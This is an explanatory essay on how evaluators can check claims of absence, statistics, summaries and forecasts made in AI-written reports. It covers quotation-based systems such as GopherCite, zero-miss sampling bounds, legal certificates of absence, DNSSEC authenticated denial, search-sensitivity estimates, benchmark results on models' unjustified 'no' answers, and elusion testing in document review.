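# Checking claims that no short quotation can confirm: absences, summaries, statistics and forecasts

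## Which claims a short quotation can settle and which it cannot

Fact-checking means comparing a claim with evidence to decide whether it is correct. Much of the text that now needs checking comes from AI systems. Readers want to know whether to rely on an AI system's answer, and a company that trains a language model needs judgements of the model's answers to train it on. The *evaluator* is the person or AI system that judges a claim. An *oversight scheme* is a set procedure by which people, often with help from AI, judge and correct the work of AI systems.

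Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepFact* that the long reports AI systems write after searching the web can each contain hundreds of claims, and that a single hard claim can take hours to check. They also asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in their own fields and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. Without AI help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

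An AI system can reduce this work by giving the evaluator evidence that is quick to check. The simplest such evidence is a *verified quotation*, a passage that a person or program has confirmed appears word for word in its source. The evaluator can check the claim "the two states signed the treaty in 1951" by reading one line, but there is no such line for the claim "no such treaty exists". Better search and better models help only so far with the second claim, because the difficulty lies in the form of the claim.

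### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite is an early system of this kind, and its developers were frank about the limits of quotation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues describe it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages, and writes a short answer followed by a passage from one of them. While the model writes the passage, the program allows only words that continue an exact match with the page, so the model cannot invent a quotation. Paid raters judge whether the answer is a plausible reply and whether the quotation is enough to convince them that the whole answer is true. The team trained a second model to predict these judgements, and used it to train GopherCite and to choose the best of many candidate answers.

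Raters judged GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google. Answers and evidence that human annotators had picked scored 83.5% on the same questions. GopherCite scored 67% on 121 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. When it skipped the roughly 30% of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its scores on the rest rose to about 90% for the Google questions and 80% for the Reddit questions.

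These percentages measure how raters judged an answer alongside its quotation, not how often the answer was true. Geoffrey Irving, who co-supervised the project, said in an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he had no estimate of the difference, but he thought false but well-supported answers were rare on those two question sets. Such answers were common on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, where raters found 59.3% of answers plausible and supported but only 22.2% truthful and informative.

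The best-known example is a question about what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that reports the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine, and raters marked the answer plausible, supported and untrue. Menick and colleagues see a deeper cause than a missed joke. Nobody has written a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a truthful system has nothing to quote. GopherCite answered correctly about the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, because someone had written an article debunking it. A scheme that rewards only quotable answers therefore pushes a system towards claims that someone has written down, whether or not they are true.

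Producing and checking exact quotations has since become routine. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote trusted documents verbatim and raised the amount of quoted text by up to 130%. The fact-checking program in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) keeps a quotation only if it has at least two words and eight characters and appears as one unbroken span in the cited passage, ignoring differences in spacing and in the style of dashes and quotation marks. Red Bull's slogan would pass this check if the cited passage contained it.

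### Witnesses and scope

One X is enough to confirm the claim "there is an X". An item that settles a claim by itself is a *witness*, and a quotation is often a good way to show one. The evaluator still has to decide whether the source is reliable and whether the passage means what it seems to mean, but has only one item to check.

"There is no X" means that nothing in the claim's *scope*, the set of things the claim is about, is an X. As with "every X is Y", one item can prove the claim false (for a general claim, such an item is a *counterexample*), but no single item can prove it true. To show that either claim is true, the evaluator needs complete or nearly complete *coverage*, which is the amount of the scope that somebody has examined.

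*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) describes an AI-written memo which stated that a company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth for the period. One line of the company's filing was enough to refute this, because it gave the figure. If the memo had been right, no single line could have confirmed it. The evaluator would have had to read the whole filing, and would then have known only that the figure was missing from that document. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests how language models handle negative answers, has them certify an absence only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question.

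Other claims do not fit in a short quotation because they depend on several passages together. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) concede in *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement of the system, that some claims need several pieces of evidence and an argument for why the claim follows. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) give the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France" in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. No single passage is enough to establish the claim, and the one about Alder does not mention Acme.

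A rule that demands one matching passage can turn correct verdicts into wrong ones in such cases. Pavlíček and colleagues had a small language model fact-check 293 claims. Their rule changed a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information" unless the model had marked at least one passage as clearly pointing the same way. The rule overturned nine verdicts, three of which had been right. In two of those three, a pair of passages together supported the claim, and the model had marked each as partial support. Nine cases are too few to show how much harm such a rule does in general.

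Statistics and summaries depend on many items. Menick and colleagues give the example "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", which no article states and which someone could establish only by counting. They thought that a debate, in which a second AI system tries and fails to produce contrary evidence, might work for claims of absence, but that statistical claims would need something stronger. A summary can mislead by leaving out evidence. An evaluator who sees an accurate quotation from one study cannot tell from it that several other teams failed to replicate the result.

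Forecasts are the hardest claims to check, because the evidence that would settle them does not exist yet. Huang and colleagues told the specialists who wrote questions for their study to avoid any that asked for predictions. That is sensible for a test, but readers of real reports often care most about the predictions.

### Rewriting a claim so that someone can check it

An evaluator who cannot settle a claim as written can often settle a more specific version of it. A claim of absence needs the scope and date of the search, a statistic needs its numerator and denominator, and a forecast needs a probability and a date on which it can be checked against a named source. The examples in the table are invented, except for the Acme claim.

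| Claim as written | What would settle it | What a short check can show | A version that someone can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: "The two states have a river treaty." | One witness, such as the treaty | That the claim is true, if the source is reliable | "The two states signed a river treaty on 4 May 1951; the treaty register holds the text." |
| Absence: "The two states have no river treaty." | Examination of every place where a treaty could be | That the claim is false, if a treaty turns up | "On 1 December 2026 the treaty register listed no river treaty between the two states." |
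| Generalisation: "Every branch files its accounts on time." | The filing date of every branch | That the claim is false, if one late filing turns up; or that late filings are probably rare | "In a random sample of 59 filings from 2025, none was late." |
| Inference: "The founder of Acme was born in France." | Every link, and the argument that joins them | Whether one particular link holds | Three separate claims, each with its own quotation |
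| Statistic: "Most patients improved." | The count of patients, the count who improved, and a definition of improvement | Whether a stated number matches its source | "Of 150 patients who began treatment, 84 scored at least five points higher after 12 weeks." |
| Summary: "The fifty reports blame poor training." | All fifty reports, read against the summary | Whether one sentence matches the report it cites | "Of the fifty reports, 31 name poor training as a cause, 12 name other causes only and 7 name none." |
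| Forecast: "Prices will fall next year." | The outcome, after the date | Whether the facts behind the forecast are right | "There is a 70% chance that the official price index for December 2027 will be below that for December 2026." |

Here is how this works on a whole paragraph. Suppose an AI system writes the following in a report on an imaginary country.

> Norland's Clean Air Act obliges cities to publish hourly nitrogen dioxide readings. No city has paid a fine under the act. Most large cities have cleaner air than before, and all of them now run a monitoring station. Evaluations credit the stations with the improvement. Norland will meet its national limit by 2030.

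A quotation can settle only the opening sentence. The sentence about large cities makes two claims that need different evidence, so the evaluator should split it first. After the evaluator has done some work with the sources, the paragraph might read like this.

> Section 12 of Norland's Clean Air Act requires cities to publish hourly nitrogen dioxide readings. On 1 December 2026 the environment ministry's register of penalties listed no fine under the act. Of the 62 cities with more than 100,000 residents, 30 recorded a lower annual mean in 2025 than in 2018, 23 did not, and 9 have no readings for 2018. All 62 appear on the ministry's list of working stations. Of the 14 evaluations in the appendix, 9 credit the stations, 3 credit newer cars and 2 name no cause. There is a 70% chance that the ministry's report for 2030, due in June 2031, will show a national mean at or below the limit.

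The revision drops the word "most" because the original sentence was true or false depending on a denominator it did not give. Thirty cities are 57% of the 53 with readings for both years, but 48% of all 62. The claim about monitoring stations is unchanged. Because it covers 62 cities and the list is available, the evaluator can check every city, which is more reliable than checking a sample. The original did not mention the three evaluations that credit newer cars, and a quotation from any of the other nine would not have revealed them.

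A rewritten claim is usually narrower than the original. The register may omit fines that local courts impose, so "no fine in the register" can be true when "no fine" is false. A writer can also narrow a claim until it is easy to confirm but useless, so the evaluator should also check whether the rewritten claim still supports the report's conclusion. The forecast is still hard to check after rewriting, because one outcome cannot show that 70% was the wrong probability. Judging stated probabilities takes many resolved forecasts, which show how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen (their *calibration*).

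### How many claims evaluators leave unsettled

In practice, people who check claims leave a large share of them open. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that checks the claims in research papers against earlier literature, the papers' own derivations and, where possible, the results of running their code. For comparison, ten master's and PhD students with reviewing experience assessed 36 papers, three students to each paper. Before seeing any system's output, they listed the claims and labelled each one Supported, Flawed, Questioned or Unverified, the last meaning that the evidence was too thin for any other label. They labelled 53.6% of the claims Unverified.

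Lack of time surely explains some of that. Yue and colleagues also had annotators list all the claims in 60 papers, including these 36, and found about 120 per paper on average. In a separate part of the study, a student reviewing a paper without AI help took 95.6 minutes on average, which would allow about 47 seconds per claim. But time doesn't explain all of it, because the annotators who made the full lists still left 1,900 of 7,300 claims (26%) Unverified. The two shares come from different lists, so the difference between them is only a rough guide to the effect of extra effort. The form of the claims matters too. A paper that calls its method new is claiming an absence, that no earlier paper contains the method, and Yue and colleagues' system has to search the literature to test it. When they switched off the literature search, the share of known problems that the system caught fell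 by 14.6 percentage points, more than when they switched off any other check.

The same pattern appears in text written by AI systems. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and compared the claims with Wikipedia. For one model, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims and contradicted 1.2%. It neither supported nor contradicted the remaining 30.5%, which does not make those claims false. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, checked whether the claims of AI research systems matched their sources, code and experiments. For the three systems they compared with their own, their counts add up to 344 claims, some of which may appear more than once. Of these, 14 conflicted with the records, and for 172, exactly half, the records were too thin to decide. Readers might discount the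 comparison between systems because the auditors had built a competing one, but undecidable claims still far outnumbered wrong ones.

In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked data-driven articles with AI tools and left only 15 of 133 claims (11.3%) unverifiable. This is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because they chose which claims to pursue and people tend to pick claims they expect to be able to settle. Yue and colleagues' students had to label every claim they listed.

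### Random samples and the zero-miss bound

When there are too many claims to check, the evaluator can check some and reason about the rest, if the sample is random. This is called a *spot-check*. Suppose a report makes 300 claims and the evaluator has time for 59. They number the claims, let a random number generator choose 59 and verify each one fully. Every claim has the same chance of selection, regardless of which ones interest the evaluator or which ones the writer expected to be checked.

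If all 59 sampled claims are correct, the *zero-miss bound* is the highest error rate still compatible with that result at a stated confidence level. Let p be the share of wrong claims in the report, n the sample size, and α the risk of false reassurance that the evaluator will accept.

The chance that n randomly drawn claims are all correct is (1 − p)^n.

Setting (1 − p)^n = α and solving for p gives the bound, p = 1 − α^(1/n).

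If the true error rate were above the bound, the probability of a clean sample would be less than α. Setting α = 0.05 gives 95% confidence, and α = 0.01 gives 99%.

| Claims checked, all correct | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 20.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

If 59 sampled claims contain no errors, error rates above about 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above about 1% takes 300 claims without errors. At 95% confidence, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit as the formula. The formula treats the draws as independent, as if the report had infinitely many claims, so the limit is slightly too cautious for a report of 300 claims.

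Here, "95% confidence" means that among reports in which more than 5% of the claims are wrong, fewer than one in twenty would produce a sample of 59 claims with no errors. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below 5%, because that chance also depends on how reliable the writer was to begin with.

The bound does not hold if the evaluator finds an error, sets that sample aside and draws another, or if somebody picked the sample for a purpose. Huang and colleagues had their specialists check 40 claims per report, favouring the important and risky ones, which helps to find errors but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Claims that the evaluator cannot settle also weaken the bound. If 53.6% of a sample of 59 ended up Unverified, as with Yue and colleagues' students, about 27 settled claims would remain. Even if all 27 were correct, the bound would rise to 10.5%,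 and it would apply only to the kind of claim that the evaluator can settle.

An evaluator can also check a wrong claim and miss the error. If s is the *sensitivity* of the check, meaning the chance that the evaluator recognises a wrong claim as wrong, the bound becomes (1 − α^(1/n)) / s. The specialists' results in Huang and colleagues' study give a rough idea of s. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists' overall score of 60.8% means that they caught between 51% and 76% of the errors, if the score measured only whether they told sound claims from unsound ones. At that sensitivity, 59 apparently clean claims rule out only error rates above a limit of between 6.5% and 9.7%.

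Even an evaluator who makes no mistakes can only support a claim about rates by checking a sample. If all 59 branch filings in a sample were on time, that supports "at least 95% of filings are on time" but not "every filing is on time". If a report of 300 claims contains exactly one fabrication, a random sample of 59 claims will miss it about four times in five.

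## Checking a claim that something does not exist

To confirm that a treaty does not exist, the evaluator needs either a source that lists every treaty of the relevant kind or a search so thorough that it would probably have found the treaty if it existed. Neither a quotation nor a random sample can confirm this.

The order of the steps matters. The evaluator first fixes the scope of the claim by writing down what would count as an instance, where it could be and in what period. They then ask whether any source is complete for that scope. If one is, they look the item up there. Otherwise, they have to examine the search itself, which gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

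The claim that no city has paid a fine under Norland's Clean Air Act shows why an evaluator should define a claim's scope before searching. The ministry's register may omit court fines, so an evaluator who searches it before deciding what counts as a fine will find no entry and may wrongly stop looking.

### Sources that are complete for the claim

*When Absence Is Evidence* states the condition formally. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. A missing item justifies the answer "no" only if the evidence is complete for S(E) and S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that the source covers everything the question asks about. Otherwise the right answer is "unknown".

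Its main example asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. Three sources list the same titles, and none of the titles contains the phrase. The official index of the whole conference justifies answering "no". The top 20 results of a keyword search don't, because they are partial. A complete index of the main track doesn't either, because the paper could have appeared in another track. This last mistake is easy to make because the index is complete for the main track. A source can also be complete for the wrong period, population or attribute. For example, a full list of fines on cities does not cover a claim about all local authorities.

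An evaluator should treat a source as partial unless something shows that it is complete. Saeed and Razniewski required their AI fact-checker to return "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence did not address a claim. Without this rule, they write, a naive judge mistakes missing evidence for contradicting evidence and counts too many claims as false. The rule suits an encyclopedia but is too strict for a complete register, where a missing entry does refute the claim that the entry exists.

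An evaluator can also read every page of an incomplete record. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) describes a program that uses the record of what a group of AI agents did to decide whether anyone carried out an obligation. It accepts "nobody did" only if every page of the record has a completed review that found nothing, and the record contains the deadline. Even then, according to the paper, reading all the supplied text does not show that the record captured every channel through which an agent could have acted.

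### Certificates of absence in law and on the internet

Courts often need proof that a record does not exist. *§ 33.13 Absence of Public Records*, part of a reference text on evidence law, gives the examples of a person who never filed a tax return or never registered a firearm. Under Rule 803(10), set out in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, US federal courts may accept testimony or an official certificate that "a diligent search failed to disclose" the record. The rule is an exception to the ban on hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside the courtroom.

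Under the rule, a certificate can help to prove that the record does not exist. It can also help to prove that the event itself never happened, but only if a public office regularly kept records of events of that kind, which is the completeness condition in legal form. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must also give written notice at least 14 days before trial, and the defendant then has 7 days to object. Rulemakers added this procedure in 2013 in response to *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, a Supreme Court case about the right to confront witnesses.

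Rule 44(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which USLegal reproduces, addresses scope more directly. The written statement must concern a search of "designated records" for an entry "of a specified tenor", so a reader knows where the official looked and for what. Washington Courts publishes a state rule with nearly the same wording. Neither the federal rules nor the state rule quantifies "diligent", so a court can't tell from a certificate how often such searches miss an existing record.

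The domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, has a stricter method. Its security extension, DNSSEC, lets the owner of a group of names sign the answers, so anyone can check where an answer came from. *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains how an owner can sign an absence. Suppose the owner has the names example.org, a.example.org and d.example.org. The owner sorts them and signs one record for each gap, including one that gives d.example.org as the next name after a.example.org. When somebody asks for b.example.org, the server sends that record. The person's software checks the signature and concludes that the name does not exist, because b would fall between a and d. The server may have to send another record to rule out a wildcard, an entry that stands in for any name without one of its own.

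A signed message that read "no such name" would be easier to produce, but an attacker could keep a copy and send it in reply to a question about a name that does exist. The signed record of a gap can be reused safely because every name in the gap really is missing. The owner can also sign all the gaps in advance. Signing each denial on demand would have meant giving every server the private key, and the hardware of the time was too slow. Signing on demand is now practical, and *Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson, 2025) sets out a standard in which the server signs a denial when the question arrives.

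Anyone can follow records of gaps from name to name and copy the whole list. A later version, NSEC3, makes this harder by replacing the names with scrambled codes. It also lets the owner leave out names that other operators run without signatures. Gieben and Mekking note that the records then cannot show whether those names exist.

The method is conclusive for domain names because the owner's list determines which names exist. Most registers only describe things that exist independently of them. A treaty can bind two states even if nobody registered it, so a signed, sorted treaty register would prove only that the register has no entry for it.

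### What a failed search is worth

Most claims of absence cannot be checked against a complete list. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no method of a given kind exists, but an evaluator checking that a fine or a treaty does not exist can rely only on a search. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test of AI systems that search the web, treats the lack of any signal that a search is complete as perhaps the most critical difficulty for these systems, which must judge for themselves whether something does not exist or they have not found it yet.

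Let p be the probability, before the search, that the item exists, and let s be the sensitivity of the search. The search can come up empty in two ways. Either the item exists and the search missed it, with probability p(1 − s), or there is no such item, with probability 1 − p. The chance that the item exists after all is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(exists | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

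This assumes that the evaluator verifies whatever the search turns up and so never counts a false match as real. With p = 0.3 and s = 0.8, the result is 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%. With s = 0.4, it is 0.18 / 0.88, or about 20%.

| Sensitivity of the search | Prior 0.05 | Prior 0.3 | Prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 20.5% | 58.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 7.9% | 31.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 10.4% |

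A failed search with sensitivity s multiplies the odds that the item exists by 1 − s. A single search needs a sensitivity of almost 98% to lower a prior of 30% to 1%. Several weaker searches can achieve the same reduction, but only if they miss different things. Two independent searches with 40% sensitivity lower the probability from 30% to about 13%. If the second search uses the same words in the same index, it will miss whatever the first one missed, and the probability will stay at about 20%, where the first search left it.

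The prior is usually the least certain number. It should come from comparable cases. If courts in 6 of 20 similar countries have fined a city under a similar act, 0.3 is a fair starting point for Norland. When readers are likely to disagree about the prior, the evaluator can report the sensitivity and let them apply their own priors.

Sometimes common sense gives a rough idea of the sensitivity. US courts accept the absence of a business record as evidence, and *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a rental car theft, where the company's computer shows no rental for the time in question. The drafters reasoned that silence is good evidence about "a matter which would ordinarily be mentioned", and rental companies do record their rentals. A national newspaper would report a fine on the capital but might well ignore one on a small town.

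### Measuring sensitivity with known and planted items

Measuring the sensitivity is better than guessing it. The evaluator collects items known to exist from a source other than the search under test. Somebody then runs the search exactly as for the real claim, and the evaluator counts how many of the items it finds. For Norland, the known items could be 20 court fines under other environmental laws, taken from newspaper reports. If the search of the court database finds 16 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 0.8.

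Testing a search on 20 items gives only a rough estimate of its sensitivity. If the search finds 16 of them, its sensitivity could be as low as 60% at 95% confidence, which would leave a 15% chance that the fine exists instead of 8%. If it finds all 20, the zero-miss bound means it could still miss up to 13.9% of items, so its sensitivity is at least 86% at the same confidence.

An evaluator who controls the collection can plant invented items in it without telling the searcher and remove them afterwards. Both known and planted items tend to make the search look better than it is, because known items are often known because they are easy to find, and people who write planted items tend to use the words a searcher would type. A fair set includes bad scans, misspellings and documents that describe a fine without using the word. The evaluator can also read a random sample of any documents the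 searcher set aside unread.

The test should run from the first query to the final verdict, because a searcher can find the right document and still dismiss it. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that their system had marked "not enough information" although the evidence could settle them. In 33 of the 34, the complete evidence was among the passages that the model read. The model abstained in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18 the system's validation rules overturned its verdict. These tests used small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. With the full collections, which for Wikipedia meant some twenty million passages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. A sensitivity measured on a small, tidy collection will therefore be too high.

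Searching for known items also shows when a search tool has stopped working. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes how a tool with a stale index still returns text, but the text is unhelpful. Searching for one known item at the start and end of a session would reveal this.

*PhantomBench* shows the limits of relying on a search alone to establish that something does not exist. Jung and Gonen (2026) wanted to test whether language models would describe terms and names that refer to nothing, and needed more than 60,000 of them. They made new terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones. They then searched for each one in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), using four styles of capitalisation, and treated a term as non-existent if they found no exact match. They acknowledge that the collection may lack some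 existing terms and would miss any coined after it ends in 2023.

Exact matching can also miss a real thing if its name has the same words in a different order. Zero matches for the invented name "Ava Tropical depression" show that nobody in the collection wrote those words in that order, but a real storm's name would put "Tropical depression" first. A few such mistakes hardly matter among 60,000 test items, but one would matter a great deal when checking a single claim of absence. The real terms from which Jung and Gonen built the invented ones would make good known items, and the share of obscure ones with no match would estimate how often a search misses something that exists.

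### What a search tool leaves out

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that an ordinary search tool returns its best few passages even when nothing in the index answers the question, so a failed search looks like a successful one. A tool that returns only the first match has the opposite problem. "There is only one reservation under this name" is a claim that no second one exists, and such a tool cannot support it because it shows one reservation whether there are one or two.

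Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, measured the effect by asking AI agents to carry out requests such as cancelling "the" reservation in a customer's name. When only one reservation matched, 36 agents built on earlier models went ahead in 80% of runs on average. When two matched but the tool returned only the first, they went ahead in 79%. The rate fell to 54% when the tool returned one match with a count of two, and to 20% when it listed both. The count should have been enough to make them stop, but many agents ignored it unless they could see the second record.

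Truncated output causes the same problem. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, describe an interface that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". They confirmed 91 silent failures by hand in 198 test cases on 15 scientific tools. That share is a poor guide to how common such failures are, because they built the test cases around suspected faults. Their more useful finding is that the agent generally reported open failures, such as refused access, but often did not mention that results might be cut short.

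Saving long output in a file and showing the agent a preview keeps everything, but the model must then fetch the rest itself, as noted in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that connects AI models to their tools. Agents rarely do so, according to work by Petrova and colleagues cited in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026). *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* also suggests replacing an empty result with a sentence such as "(completed with no output)", so that it does not look like a tool failure.

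A good search log makes all of this visible to someone who was not there. For Norland's courts it might read as follows.

> We checked the claim that no Norland court fined a city under the Clean Air Act between 1 January 2019 and 30 November 2026. On 1 December 2026, we searched the judiciary's online database, which contains all appeal judgments and most lower-court judgments, for "Clean Air Act" with "city", "municipality" or "council". We retrieved and read all 212 results the database reported, and encountered no errors. When we tested the same procedure on 20 known environmental fines, it found 16. We did not search sealed judgments or out-of-court settlements.

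Any difference between the three counts reveals a cap, a truncated page or unread results. The exact queries let another person rerun the search and notice search terms that the first searcher missed.

### How often AI systems answer "no" without grounds

Evaluators increasingly use language models for this kind of judgement. *When Absence Is Evidence* introduced CROWN-QA in August 2026 to test whether models can tell a justified "no" from a gap in the evidence. Its synthetic part has 2,500 pairs. Both items in a pair contain the same question and the same facts, but only one has a source that is complete for the question. A second part has 533 sets built from real conference proceedings and drug labels, each with a complete source, a source that is complete for something narrower, and a partial source.

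The test covered three small models. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B answered "no" when it should have answered "unknown" in 37.2% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 40.8% and Gemma-4-12B in 76.0%. The first figure in each table cell is this rate, and the second is the rate of the opposite error, answering "unknown" when the evidence justified "no".

| Instructions to the model | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
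|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| The completeness rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| The rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| The rule, with "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Writing out both scopes first | 20.4% / 14.0% | 13.3% / 11.0% | 55.6% / 1.9% |

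Stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped all three models overall. Telling them to prefer "unknown" mostly replaced one type of error with the other, at least for Qwen and Haiku.

No instruction reliably got the models to recognize a partial source when only the kind of source showed that it was partial. In one pair, the two versions differ only in whether the titles come from "the master index" of the proceedings or from "the highlights digest". With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both halves right in at least 94.9% of pairs when the text described the coverage openly, but in only 6.4% to 15.1% when they had to infer it from the kind of source. When they failed, it was nearly always because they treated the digest as if it were the index.

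The models showed the same weakness on the real proceedings. Given the same instructions, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for 98.1% of the narrower indexes but only 27.8% of the partial lists. The models also misdescribed sources when they had to write out the scopes, and errors most often began in the description of what the evidence covered. It is therefore safer for a person to find out whether a source is complete and write the answer into the evidence, as in "these are 40 of about 900 titles", before a model judges the claim.

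CROWN-QA did not test larger models, but two other studies provide evidence about them. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, never went ahead when the tool counted or listed a second reservation. They went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs when the tool showed only the first match without comment. A note beside the result that others might exist cut this to between 3% and 14%. When the same limit appeared only in the tool's description, the models still went ahead in 38% to 81% of runs. Stronger models evidently respond when the result itself indicates that it may be incomplete, but much less reliably when they have to remember and apply a limit from the tool's description.

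Chandradevan and colleagues made a harder test by deleting the passages that would answer 557 questions from an index of 21 million passages. When the search tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 57% of the questions on average, up from 28% with the ordinary tool. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%, and otherwise answered from memory. They were right about 39% of the time. That can be useful to someone who wants the answer, but their replies are poor evidence of whether the index contains it. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence worked better on these two models than the tool's message, but they still declined only 17.3% of the questions.

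## Estimating what a search or document review missed

Testing a search on known items shows how often it finds items like them. If the collection is fixed and the evaluator can open anything in it, reading a random sample of what the search left out is a more direct test. Much of the work on this test comes from lawsuits, where each side may have to hand over every document relevant to the other's requests, and neither can see what the other left out.

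A company may hold millions of emails, far more than its lawyers can read. In *technology-assisted review*, software ranks or labels the documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and people read only some of them. The documents that the software sets aside and nobody reads are the *excluded pool*. The *elusion rate* is the share of this pool that is relevant. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, and it is usually what the other side wants to know.

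Searchers are bad at estimating how much they have missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents. Across 51 requests, they had found 20% on average. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, which may explain their confidence, since they could not see the relevant documents they had missed.

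### The elusion test

The test has four steps.

1. Freeze the process. Fix the software's settings, the cutoff and the list of excluded documents, and write down the sample size and the worst acceptable result.
2. Number the documents in the excluded pool and let a random number generator choose the sample.
3. Give the sample to someone who knows the case and took no part in the review, and have them label every document as relevant or not.
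4. Compute the range of elusion rates compatible with the count, multiply it by the size of the pool, and compare the result with the number of relevant documents found.

If the reader finds nothing relevant, the upper end of the range is the zero-miss bound. If the reader finds k relevant documents in a sample of n, it is the largest elusion rate q for which

P(Bin(n, q) ≤ k) ≥ α

Here Bin(n, q) is the number of relevant documents in a random sample of n from a pool with elusion rate q. If the elusion rate were above the upper end of the range, the chance of finding this few relevant documents would be less than α. The lower end is set the same way, using the chance of finding at least this many. A 95% range uses α = 0.025 at each end.

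Lilith Bat-Leah's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives an example of a review that excludes 100,000 documents. A reader checks 383 of them and finds that 5 (1.3%) are relevant. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 3%, so the review missed roughly 400 to 3,000 relevant documents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents it found.

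| Relevant documents found | Recall with 3,000 missed | Recall with 400 missed |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 91% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 77% | 96% |
| 4,000 | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 71% |

The sample size of 383 came from a common software setting of 95% confidence and a margin of error of five percentage points. That margin suits an opinion poll better than a pool in which about 1% of documents are relevant. Lawyers are similarly attached to samples of 2,399, which give a margin of two points. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) call this "an odd fixation" in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*. In a pool of 100,000, two points is 2,000 documents, twice as many as the review in the last row found.

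A better method is to work backwards from the recall the review has to show. With 4,000 relevant documents found and a target of 75%, the review can have missed at most 1,333, an elusion rate of 1.33%. Bat-Leah calculates that finding no more than 7 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 would keep the top of the estimated range for elusion below that rate. If the sample contains 3 relevant documents, the estimated range for recall is 83% to 99%.

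Reviewers can instead sample the whole collection, which measures recall directly but usually requires reading far more documents. Yang and colleagues estimate that a margin of error of five percentage points on recall requires a sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers would have to read about 38,500 documents to find that many.

### Why someone has to read the excluded pool

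*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that a review cannot be judged by the documents it selected without also checking the excluded pool.

A procedure that can get relevance labels only for the documents the software selected cannot give a useful upper limit on how much relevant material the software missed, if that limit must hold at least 95% of the time whatever the true labels are. This is so even if the procedure knows which documents were selected and has the text of every document. For any collection, there could be a second one with the same documents and the same labels on the selected ones, but in which every excluded document is relevant. The procedure receives the same information in both cases, so it reports the same limits. In the second collection the software missed every excluded document, so at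 least 95% of the time the limit must be at least as large as the excluded pool. The same is therefore true of the first collection, even if none of its excluded documents are relevant.
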